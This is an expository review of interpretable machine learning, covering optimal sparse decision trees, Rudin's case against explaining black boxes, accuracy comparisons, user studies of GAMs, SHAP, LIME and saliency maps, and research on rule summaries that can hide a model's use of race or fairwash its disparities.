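Standard programs build a decision tree one question at a time, always choosing the question that helps most at that step. They can therefore miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose a side effect occurs in all patients who take exactly one of two drugs and in no others, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either drug alone leaves the error rate at 50%, but asking about both removes every error.

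*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) instead searches for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A *leaf* is an endpoint of the tree that holds a prediction. If λ is 0.01, a tree with 4 leaves and 12% errors scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, and one with 8 leaves and 9% errors scores 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, so the smaller tree is better. If λ is 0.005, the scores are 0.14 and 0.13, and the larger tree is better. With 1,000 training cases and λ at 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than ten mistakes. *Branches* (2024) penalizes questions instead of leaves. For yes/no questions, both penalties rank trees the same way, because a tree always has one more leaf than it has questions.

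The search avoids checking every tree by proving that some can't be the best. For example, if two patients have identical features but only one dies, every tree must be wrong about one of them. Adding up such cases gives a minimum number of errors. If that minimum plus the penalty for leaves is worse than the total for the best tree found so far, the program can discard the tree and everything that could grow from it.

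Numerical features still make the search large. The method in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) turns each feature into yes/no questions, with a cut-off between every two neighbouring values, so an age column with 60 different ages produces 59 questions.

"Optimal" here means best by this formula on the training data. An optimal tree may not be the most accurate on new patients. It also may not be the easiest to follow, because the formula includes the number of leaves but not the number of questions leading to each one.

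### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop SLIM, argues that people making high-stakes decisions in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes.

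Part of her objection is that post hoc explanations may not faithfully represent the model. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. If it agreed every time, it could replace the black box.

The journal version of *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* disputes the usual defense of black boxes, that they are more accurate. It calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. A further argument is that many datasets probably have a large *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. A large set of varied models is likely to include some simple ones.

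The models also performed similarly on the pneumonia data, where logistic regression, a random forest, a boosting method and both additive models had AUCs between 0.843 and 0.858. Noise in the data is one reason to expect similar results. If patients with the same records often have different outcomes, even the most complex model can't predict every outcome, so it can't outperform a simple one by as much.

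But the argument doesn't prove that every dataset has a simple and accurate model. Even where one exists, it may be hard to find, a problem that the search methods for point scores and trees partly solve. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and it doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

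### How much accuracy is lost

Babic and Cohen (2023) partly agree in *Algorithmic Explainability*. They call explanations of black boxes "fool's gold", but argue that choosing an interpretable model may sometimes mean accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly.

Three sets of comparisons show how much the answer varies. Caruana and colleagues tested models on the pneumonia data and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues predicted which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care.

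| Task and measure | Best interpretable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, AUC | 0.858 (GA2M) | 0.849 (boosting) |
| Return to hospital, AUC | 0.783 (GA2M) | 0.784 (boosting) |
| Students, accuracy | 88% (logistic regression) | 89% (boosted trees) |
| Houses, accuracy | 88% (logistic regression) | 89% (boosted trees) |
| Houses, correct among the top quarter | 78% (decision tree) | 85% (boosted trees) |
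| Intensive-care deaths, AUC | 0.872 (GA2M) | 0.870 (neural network) |

The clearest loss is in the fifth row, which assumes that tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses. For every 100 houses they inspect, the black box picks seven more that are above the threshold. The gap in overall accuracy is only one point, so a developer who checked only that measure would miss most of the difference. However, Bell and colleagues' interpretable models were all trees or linear models, and an additive model might have closed some of the gap.

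The tie in intensive care depended on giving the GA2M 714 features, which produced far more graphs than a doctor could review. Hegselmann and colleagues then cut the model to 34 graphs of single features and 34 of feature pairs so that people could check it. The AUC fell to 0.850, and a second measure, which gives more weight to identifying the patients who die, fell from 0.533 to 0.456. Even within one family of interpretable models, making a model short enough to read can reduce its accuracy.

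INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's online magazine, describes a larger comparison with similar results. The comparison covered nearly 100 datasets, and on almost 70% of them a more explainable model could replace a black box without loss of accuracy.

Recent work hasn't necessarily added new evidence. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) states that explainable boosting machines match leading black boxes, but it cites earlier studies for this. The existing results show that interpretable models are sometimes, but not always, less accurate than black boxes. For a new dataset, the developer has to train both kinds of model and compare them on the measure that matters for the decision. All these comparisons use tabular data, so they don't show whether this holds for text or images.

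### Data scientists and planted errors

Rudin's advice assumes that people can read interpretable models correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with data scientists, who should find it easier than most. The researchers used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and planted several faults in the data. In one, they changed the age to 38 in 10% of the records of high earners, which caused a sharp spike in the age graph.

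Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore the data and a model. Six worked with a GAM and five with a black box explained by SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers then asked questions related to six problems, and counted a problem as found if the person showed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | People who noticed it (of 11) |
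|---|---|
| 1994 data may not suit present-day use | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| The same information in two features | 3 |
| Arbitrary grouping of working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 |

Without studying a graph, an experienced data scientist could recognise the two problems that most people noticed. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

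Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. People with the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for readiness to deploy.

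GAM users answered more of the four factual questions correctly than SHAP users, and found the work less demanding. This favours the interpretable model, but the charts also differed in design, which may explain part of the difference. Few people in either group knew what the axes meant. Only 1.9% accurately described the score axis on the graphs of single features, and 47.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

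More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who were more confident in their understanding also tended to score higher on the factual questions, with a correlation of 0.49.

### Doctors reading risk curves

Hegselmann and colleagues studied doctors, who would have to approve a medical model. Twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany watched a ten-minute video and then examined eight graphs from the reduced intensive-care model. Four graphs showed a single feature and four showed a pair of features. Half of the eight graphs contradicted medical knowledge.

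The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also answered yes/no questions about each graph, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. They typically rated their own understanding as "certain". They did about as well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others. They complained most often about jagged curves and faint heat maps.

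The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected little agreement, and think the doctors demanded different levels of medical validity. Some accepted most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched what they knew. This is a problem for the kind of repair Caruana and colleagues propose, since different doctors might produce different models. A hospital would need a way to settle these disagreements, and the study didn't test whether discussion would help.

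The study had no comparison group using another type of model, and the doctors interpreted one graph at a time. They never had to combine all 68 to predict the model's output for a patient, so the 83% doesn't measure forward simulation. The sample question sheet labels the risk scale "log10-odds", although the paper converts it to percentages using natural logarithms. A doctor who took the label literally would think one unit multiplies the odds by 10, when it multiplies them by about 2.7.

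### When a black box seems easier to predict

Bell and colleagues directly compared interpretable models and black boxes. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in property for the housing task. Each person saw one interpretable model (a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram) and one black box (a random forest with or without SHAP explanations). For every model, participants first saw an overview that included each feature's overall importance.

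With each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, then named the feature that had the most influence on the model overall. On average, they did no better on either task with the interpretable models than with the black boxes. Their prediction scores were highest with the black box without SHAP in education and the black box with SHAP in housing. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

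Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded people. Participants who reported being confused were substantially worse at predicting the output, except when they used the black box without SHAP, which gave them the least to read. Bell and colleagues also found that many people picked the wrong feature for the decision tree because they assumed that the question at the top, or one near the bottom, must be the most important. The second task was itself confusing, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because it showed a single student or house but asked about the model as a whole.

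The study is weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally understandable. Each person made only one prediction per model, and with about 160 answers for each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly ±11 points. Bell and colleagues also conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable option. But the black box that beat the decision tree by seven points on houses was a set of boosted trees, which participants never saw. The random forest they saw scored 78% on that measure, the same as the decision tree.

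Participants' own knowledge could also explain why they did so well with so little information. The random forest was right about 87% of the students, so a teacher could often predict its answer by ignoring the model and judging whether the student would fail. Someone given a formula or diagram might instead try to work through it and make a mistake. Bell and colleagues describe the test profiles as random and don't mention using equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, which would have cancelled the teacher's advantage.

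## Rule summaries of black boxes, and how they can mislead

An organisation that doesn't want to replace its black box can train a small interpretable model to copy the black box's answers, and give people the copy to read. Such a copy is a global post hoc explanation, so Rudin's warning about unfaithful explanations applies to it. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) built copies out of if-then rules with a method called BETA. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presented nearly the same method under the name MUSE. Lakkaraju's later work showed that a rule summary can match a black box almost perfectly and still mislead people about it.

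### Rules within subgroups

Both methods produce a *two-level decision set*. Each outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as men under 50, and the inner rules under it describe how the black box treats people in that subgroup. The 2017 paper gives this example for a neural network that predicts depression, based on the records of about 33,000 people from an online health portal:

- Men under 50
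  - past depression, no insomnia, no melancholy: healthy
  - past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness: depressed
- Women aged 50 or over
  - family history of depression, melancholy and tiredness, but no insomnia: depressed
  - no family history, insomnia, melancholy or tiredness: healthy
- Default
  - past depression and insomnia, no tiredness, no exercise: depressed
  - weight gain, tiredness and melancholy, no past depression: depressed
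  - family history, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness: depressed

Each rule is a triple (q, s, c), and a person who satisfies the outer condition q and the inner condition s gets the answer c. If someone satisfies several rules, the summary uses the one that agrees most often with the black box. If someone satisfies none, the summary gives the answer that the black box most often gives to such people.

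A 30-year-old woman with no symptoms and no history of depression satisfies none of the seven rules. Patients like her are presumably common, yet Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their summaries cover 95% to 98% of people, so the printed rules may be only part of a summary.

The two levels also let users choose what the summary is about. A doctor might want to know what the network predicts for smokers who don't exercise, but the rules above don't include smoking. If she enters "exercise" and "smoking", the program removes every possible outer condition that uses any other feature, so it has to build its subgroups from those two. It then looks for inner rules that describe the network's behaviour within each subgroup.

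### Scoring and searching

MUSE finds its candidate conditions the same way the 2016 decision-set method does. It then scores sets of rules on five quantities and puts fixed limits on three others. For the depression example, the last column gives the values that can be calculated from the rules alone.

| | Quantity | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Disagreement: people who satisfy a rule but get a different answer from the black box, added up over the rules | Lower is better | |
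| Ambiguity | Rule overlap: people who satisfy two rules at once, added up over the pairs of rules | Lower is better | |
| | Cover: people who satisfy at least one rule | Higher is better | |
| Readability | Total conditions, counting an outer condition again for each rule under it | Lower is better | 35 |
| | Feature overlap: features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule | Lower is better | 0 |
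| | Number of rules | At most 20 | 7 |
| | Conditions in any one outer or inner part | At most 7 | 4 |
| | Number of outer conditions | At most 5 | 3, with the default |

The score is a weighted sum:

λ1 × (P − total conditions) + λ2 × (O − feature overlap) + λ3 × (O′ − rule overlap) + λ4 × cover + λ5 × (F − disagreement)

P, O, O′ and F are large constants like those in the 2016 score. Disagreement leaves out people who satisfy no rule, so any mistakes the summary makes about them don't affect the score.

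The search starts from the single best rule. It deletes rules or swaps in new ones as long as each change respects the limits and raises the score by more than a tiny factor. When no change helps, the program sets the result aside, starts again with the unused candidates, and finally keeps the best of four rounds. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that with k limits the result scores at least

1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

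of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. For three limits this is about 0.19, or roughly a fifth.

This guarantee has the same weakness as the 2016 method's guarantee, because a summary with no rules meets it when the weights are comparable.

The proof also wrongly assumes that whenever two collections of rules respect a limit and one is larger, some rule from the larger collection can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. If the limit were one outer condition, for example, neither rule from a collection of two rules about women could be added to a collection with one rule about men. The same can happen with a limit of five, so the published argument doesn't establish the guarantee for MUSE.

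### How well the summaries match, and how well people read them

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared MUSE with ordinary decision sets, decision lists and a rule-based variant of LIME, all trained to copy a five-layer neural network on the depression data. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE agreed with the network on about 80% of people, while the other methods needed at least twenty to agree as often. The 2017 paper gives about 85% for BETA in the same comparison. When the researchers counted rules instead of conditions, MUSE and the ordinary decision set did about equally well.

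Ten conditions per rule is a lot to read, twice the average in the printed depression rules. How good 80% fidelity is depends on how often the network predicts "healthy". If it predicted that for 75% of people, the one-line summary "everyone is healthy" would have 75% fidelity.

For the user study, the researchers randomly gave each of 33 people one of three summaries of the network and asked them five questions. In one question, the patient was a 65-year-old woman, and participants had to say whether they could be absolutely sure that she was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Under the rules above, they could be sure only if she also had no insomnia, melancholy, tiredness or family history of depression. Another 11 people answered the same questions with summaries whose outer conditions used the features in the question.

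| Summary | Correct answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Ordinary decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, with features chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

Both papers report these numbers, so they evidently describe the same study. If the three groups were the same size, each gave 55 answers, and MUSE led the ordinary decision set by about three correct answers. The differences in time are larger and probably matter more, though neither paper reports how much times varied between people. The last row shows how much customising can help someone who has a particular question and knows which features it involves. In a separate survey, all 12 people said they would rather use MUSE than LIME for such questions, but they didn't have to answer any.

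The researchers marked answers against the summary's rules rather than the network's predictions, so the study tested whether people could read the summary. At 80% to 85% fidelity, someone who read the rules perfectly would still predict the network's output incorrectly for 15% to 20% of patients.

### A close match that hides the deciding feature

Raising fidelity would reduce those errors, but Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that even a summary with 100% fidelity can mislead. Two models can give the same answers while using different features if those features are correlated in the data.

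In an invented example, a model classifies 100 defendants as high-risk or low-risk. It uses only race, and labels everyone of race B high-risk. The summary of the model is "if the defendant lives in the south, high-risk; otherwise low-risk".

| Race | Postcode | Defendants | Model | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 48 | low | low |
| A | South | 2 | low | high |
| B | North | 1 | high | low |
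| B | South | 49 | high | high |

The summary matches the model's output on 97 of the 100 defendants but does not include race. Only the other three defendants could reveal which feature the model uses. If everyone lived in their group's usual area, the fidelity would be 100% and the data would contain no sign of the problem.

A forward-simulation test wouldn't reveal it either, because someone who had read the summary would predict 97% of the model's answers correctly. A counterfactual test would reveal it, because the same reader would wrongly predict every time that the model's answer would stay the same if a defendant's race were different and the postcode unchanged.

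Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out when a misleading summary must exist. Let d be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the black box. Let r be the same share for the best model of any kind that avoids the forbidden features, and let a be the extra disagreement that comes from keeping those features out of a summary of that model. Then some summary without the forbidden features disagrees with the black box on at most

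d + 2r + a

of cases. If d is 2% and r and a are 1% each, the total is 5%, so a user who insists on 95% fidelity could still receive a summary that hides the use of race. The more precisely other features reveal a person's race, the smaller r becomes.

### Would law students deploy the model?

To find out whether such summaries change people's minds, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The students first looked at the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and said which a model should and shouldn't use. They found race and gender the most objectionable, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court the most relevant.

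The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the relevant features. The model was a two-level decision set, so they could show it to some students as a baseline. They made three summaries of it with a modified version of MUSE, which can remove chosen features from the candidate rules and reward the use of others. They randomly assigned each of 41 students to see either the model or one summary, warned them that the explanations were only correlational, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The numbers of people in the table were inferred from the published percentages.

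| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% (1 of 11) |
| Summary | included | included | 98.9% | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Summary | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% (7 of 10) |
| Summary | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% (probably 8 of 9) |

Only about 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would have deployed the model, compared with about 15 of the 19 who didn't. The small sample can't explain a difference that large. The students' written reasons also show that most based their decision on whether race and gender appeared. The study can't show whether adding the jail and court record also helped, since 70% and 88% differ by only one or two people.

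The students' reaction also shows that a list of features isn't enough to judge a model by. A model that openly used the last summary's rules would make the same decision as the original for 98.2% of defendants. Students who objected to the original because of whom it would keep in jail should have objected to that model too.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore the model instead of giving them one fixed summary. The remaining six students could ask MUSE for different summaries, including ones with race and gender as the outer conditions, and only one student trusted the model. Exploring helps people who already suspect a particular feature if the tool lets them ask about it, but a company could remove race from the tool just as the researchers removed it from the summaries.

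Exploration can also produce false alarms. If the invented model above used only postcode, the summary "if race B, high-risk" would still match it on 97 of 100 defendants, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model used race. Lakkaraju and Bastani therefore also point to methods that try to identify which features cause the model's answers.

### Summaries that make a model look fairer

The postcode summary hides the use of race but not its effects. It labels 49 of the 50 defendants of race B high-risk and only 2 of the 50 of race A, so anyone who compared the two groups would notice the disparity. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could also hide much of it. They use "fairwashing" to mean giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

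They imagine a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who are suing it. Their program, LaundryML, searches for decision lists with low values of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in how often they get a "yes". A higher β puts more weight on keeping the gap small and less on fidelity. The program returns 50 lists for each setting, and the company can pick whichever suits it.

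One black box predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. FairML, a tool that ranks features by influence, put gender second for the black box and last for the list. The other black box predicted reoffending in Florida, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The list chosen for it had a gap of 8 points but agreed with the black box on only 74.8% of people, so an auditor who checked its fidelity might well reject it.

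Local explanations are easier to manipulate, because each needs to match the black box on only one person. Aïvodji and colleagues tested 2,634 rejected women from the income data and, for each one, found a decision list that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the work with four datasets, several types of black box and four measures of unfairness. Simple logistic regressions could halve the unfairness while keeping fidelity above a minimum that ranged from 81% to 96% across datasets. The 2019 experiments had suggested that such summaries fit the suing group slightly better than other people, which might have made them detectable. In the new experiments, fidelity was about as high for people outside the group, and even for other black boxes trained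 on the same task, so a drop in fidelity is not a reliable warning sign.

Hiding a gap in outcomes lowers fidelity, while hiding a feature may not. Suppose two groups are the same size and the black box has a gap of 26 points between them. A summary with a gap of 13 points must give at least 6.5% of people a different answer from the black box's, so its fidelity can't exceed 93.5%. Consistent with this, the reoffending data had the largest gaps (24 to 28 points by the same measure) and the lowest fidelity. On the credit-card data, the original gap was only two or three points, so there was little gap to hide.

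As a remedy, Aïvodji and colleagues propose computing the smallest and largest unfairness among all summaries with high fidelity. If summaries with at least 95% fidelity could have gaps from 2 to 15 points, an auditor would know that a 3-point gap in one summary is no evidence that the model is fair. The range doesn't show whether the company chose its summary dishonestly. Computing it also requires the black box's answers, and an auditor who has those answers and people's race or sex could measure the model's own gap directly. This would show whether the groups get different outcomes, but not whether the model uses race or sex to produce them.

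### Summaries that hold when the data shift

A summary that relies on the wrong feature also stops working when the data change. If the 100 invented defendants came from a city where both races were spread evenly over the north and south, the postcode summary would agree with the model only half the time. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, use this fact to build better summaries. Their method, ROPE, looks for the summary E that minimises

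average over people x of the largest value, over allowed changes δ, of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

where B is the black box, and the loss is high when E and B disagree. An allowed change alters a few features by a limited amount. In other words, the program also asks the black box about altered versions of each person and judges the summary by the version it handles worst.

One altered version of each invented defendant has a different race but the same postcode. This change alters the model's output but not the postcode summary's, so the summary is wrong about at least one version of every defendant. A summary that uses race is right about every version. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing one feature by an allowed amount shifts the outputs of the summary and the black box by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

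"Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations" tested ROPE on bail decisions, high-school graduation and diabetes. For each, summaries of a neural network were built on data from one state, school district or county, and their fidelity was measured again on data from another.

| Summary | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
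| ROPE, several decision sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

MUSE's fidelity fell by more than a fifth each time. The fidelity of a single ROPE decision set fell much less, partly because it started lower. On the bail data, it was 11 points lower than MUSE's in the original state and only 2 points higher in the new one.

The version with several decision sets did best everywhere, but its predictions still differed from the network's for 22% to 29% of people in the new places. It is also harder to use. It divides people into clusters and gives each cluster its own rules. To find the rules for a new person, a reader has to work out which cluster's typical member that person most resembles. The MUSE paper had criticised LIME for a similar problem, because LIME doesn't make clear which of its local models applies to whom.

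When the "black box" was itself a decision set, the researchers could check whether a summary had recovered its rules. On the bail data, a single ROPE decision set recovered about six of those rules on average and MUSE about four, although both were built from the other state's records.

ROPE therefore makes a summary less likely to substitute postcode for race by accident. It protects only against the kinds of change its designer allows for, so it could still fail on a new population that differs in many features at once. It also can't stop a company from misleading people deliberately, since the company can choose a different method. To check whether the black box uses race, an outsider would need access to it, and could then change the race in a defendant's record and see whether the answer changes.

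## Whether explanations of single predictions help people predict the model

A rule summary describes a black box as a whole, but the most widely used explanation methods explain one prediction at a time. After reading a few of these explanations, a person still has to predict what the model will do with the next case. In most experiments, explanations have made little measurable difference to how well people do this. The exceptions give some idea of what a useful explanation needs to contain.

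### How the methods work

Suppose a black-box model gives the film review "slow but funny" a 70% chance of being positive. LIME explains this prediction by deleting words and recording how the output changes. In this simplified example, it can delete only "slow" and "funny".

| "Slow" | "Funny" | Black box | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| deleted | kept | 0.90 | 0.95 |
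| kept | deleted | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.50 | 0.45 |

LIME normally gives more weight to versions close to the original. If all four count equally, the linear model that fits best is

output = 0.45 − 0.30 × slow + 0.50 × funny

where each word counts as 1 if kept and 0 if deleted. The weight of "funny" is the average output with the word (0.80) minus the average without it (0.30). The linear model is off by 0.05 each time because "slow" does more damage when "funny" is missing, and a single weight can't express that.

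SHAP approximates the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with no words and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. Adding "slow" first lowers the output by 0.40, and adding it after "funny" lowers it by 0.20, so its share is the average, −0.30. The share of "funny" is +0.50. The shares and the starting value add up exactly to the black box's output (0.50 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.70). SHAP and LIME give the same weights here because there are only two words, but they can differ when there are more.

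*Anchors* looks for a condition that makes the model's answer very likely to stay the same. Both versions that contain "funny" score above 0.5, so the explanation could be "if the review contains 'funny', the answer is positive". That rule gives no information about reviews without the word.

A *prototype* model explains its answer with a similar known case. In Hase and Bansal's version, a neural network turns each review into a point in space, and the answer is the class of the nearest prototype. Similarity is e^(−d²), where d is the distance, so a prototype at distance 1 scores 0.37 and one at distance 2 scores 0.02. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) used a similar design in which every prototype affects the answer. Accuracy generally rose until the model had about 1,000 prototypes, so the few that a reader sees are a small part of the calculation.

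For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*. The basic kind shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the image with random noise added. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser map.

### Watching the model answer questions

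In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. Some of its answers were odd in predictable ways. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour in the picture, even if the object wasn't there.

The researchers recruited 280 online workers. Each saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted which of 1,000 possible answers it would give.

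| | Will it be correct? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 58% (always say "correct") | 31% (the model's most common answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Workers with feedback after each practice guess | 76% | 51% |

People learned a good deal about the model from fifty rounds of feedback. The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them), maps of the image regions and words the model gave most weight to, and Grad-CAM maps. None of them significantly changed how well people predicted the model, with or without feedback.

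Hase and Bansal later criticised the design because people saw explanations of the same cases they had to predict, which can reveal the answer. But this flaw should have made the explanations look more useful, so it can't explain the lack of benefit.

The explanations did contain some useful information. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the model's failures. A network that used the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73% of the time. One that used the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time, but this fell to 61% with only the top five, so the bar chart left out most of what would have helped. The maps may have contained clues that people couldn't pick up from 50 examples, though the networks had far more examples. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that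 weren't there.

### Tables and text

Hase and Bansal tested explanations on movie reviews and on the income records described earlier. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tested LIME, Anchors, prototypes and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of small edits that reverse the model's answer. They also tested a composite of all four.

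The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns divide the answers by type of data, and the last two divide the same answers by type of test.

| | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
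| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and neither is very reliable. Even if the explanations had no effect, 20 independent comparisons would be expected to produce one result that met the usual 5% threshold by chance. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is useless for text.

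Prototype explanations come from a prototype model, so the students who saw them were predicting a different model from the one that LIME and Anchors explained. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case in question, as they could in the counterfactual test.

More explanation didn't clearly help either. Students rated the composite among the best explanations, but it added only 0.3 points on tables.

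One of the counterfactual questions shows how explanations can help. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Students had to predict whether it would still be classified as positive after edits such as replacing "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edits kept the positive words and replaced the negative word with a similar one, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive, which it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6 without them.

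The other review began "A bittersweet film" and praised its "human events". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's answer changed from positive to negative. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive answer, so its rule no longer applied. LIME had started from a baseline of 0.91 and given each of its five words a weight smaller than 0.04, so a reader would conclude that changing those words hardly mattered. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct. LIME's weights describe the words in the original review, so they couldn't show the effect of a new word such as "devoid".

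### Editing the input

People might learn how a model behaves more easily if they can choose their own examples. In the fake-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, 173 people guessed how a classifier would label 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. After each guess, they edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, and saw its output change as they typed. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so a typical participant saw the classifier's output on about 225 texts.

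Some groups also saw explanations during practice, shown as highlighted words. For the BERT classifier, one group saw LIME explanations and another saw *integrated gradients*, a method related to saliency maps that adds up the effects of small changes between a neutral starting input and the real one. Two other groups saw word weights from a simpler, linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to copy BERT. One of these two groups also saw the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each verdict.

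| Explanation during practice | Correct predictions | Test verdicts people managed to reverse | Average drop in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

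None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. But the word list, a global explanation, clearly helped them edit, even though they no longer had it during the test. The list came from a model that copied BERT and agreed with it on 88% of a large set of other reviews.

People also failed to predict the logistic regression, although its word weights described it exactly. This may be because predicting a verdict means weighing all the words in a review. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and a model that gives every word its own weight has far more than eight. The 3-point advantage that the weights gave people in editing against the logistic regression is uncertain. Arora and colleagues call it significant, but their confidence interval, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

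People paid attention to the explanations. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words people replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with about 20% expected by chance. But changing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by the other methods.

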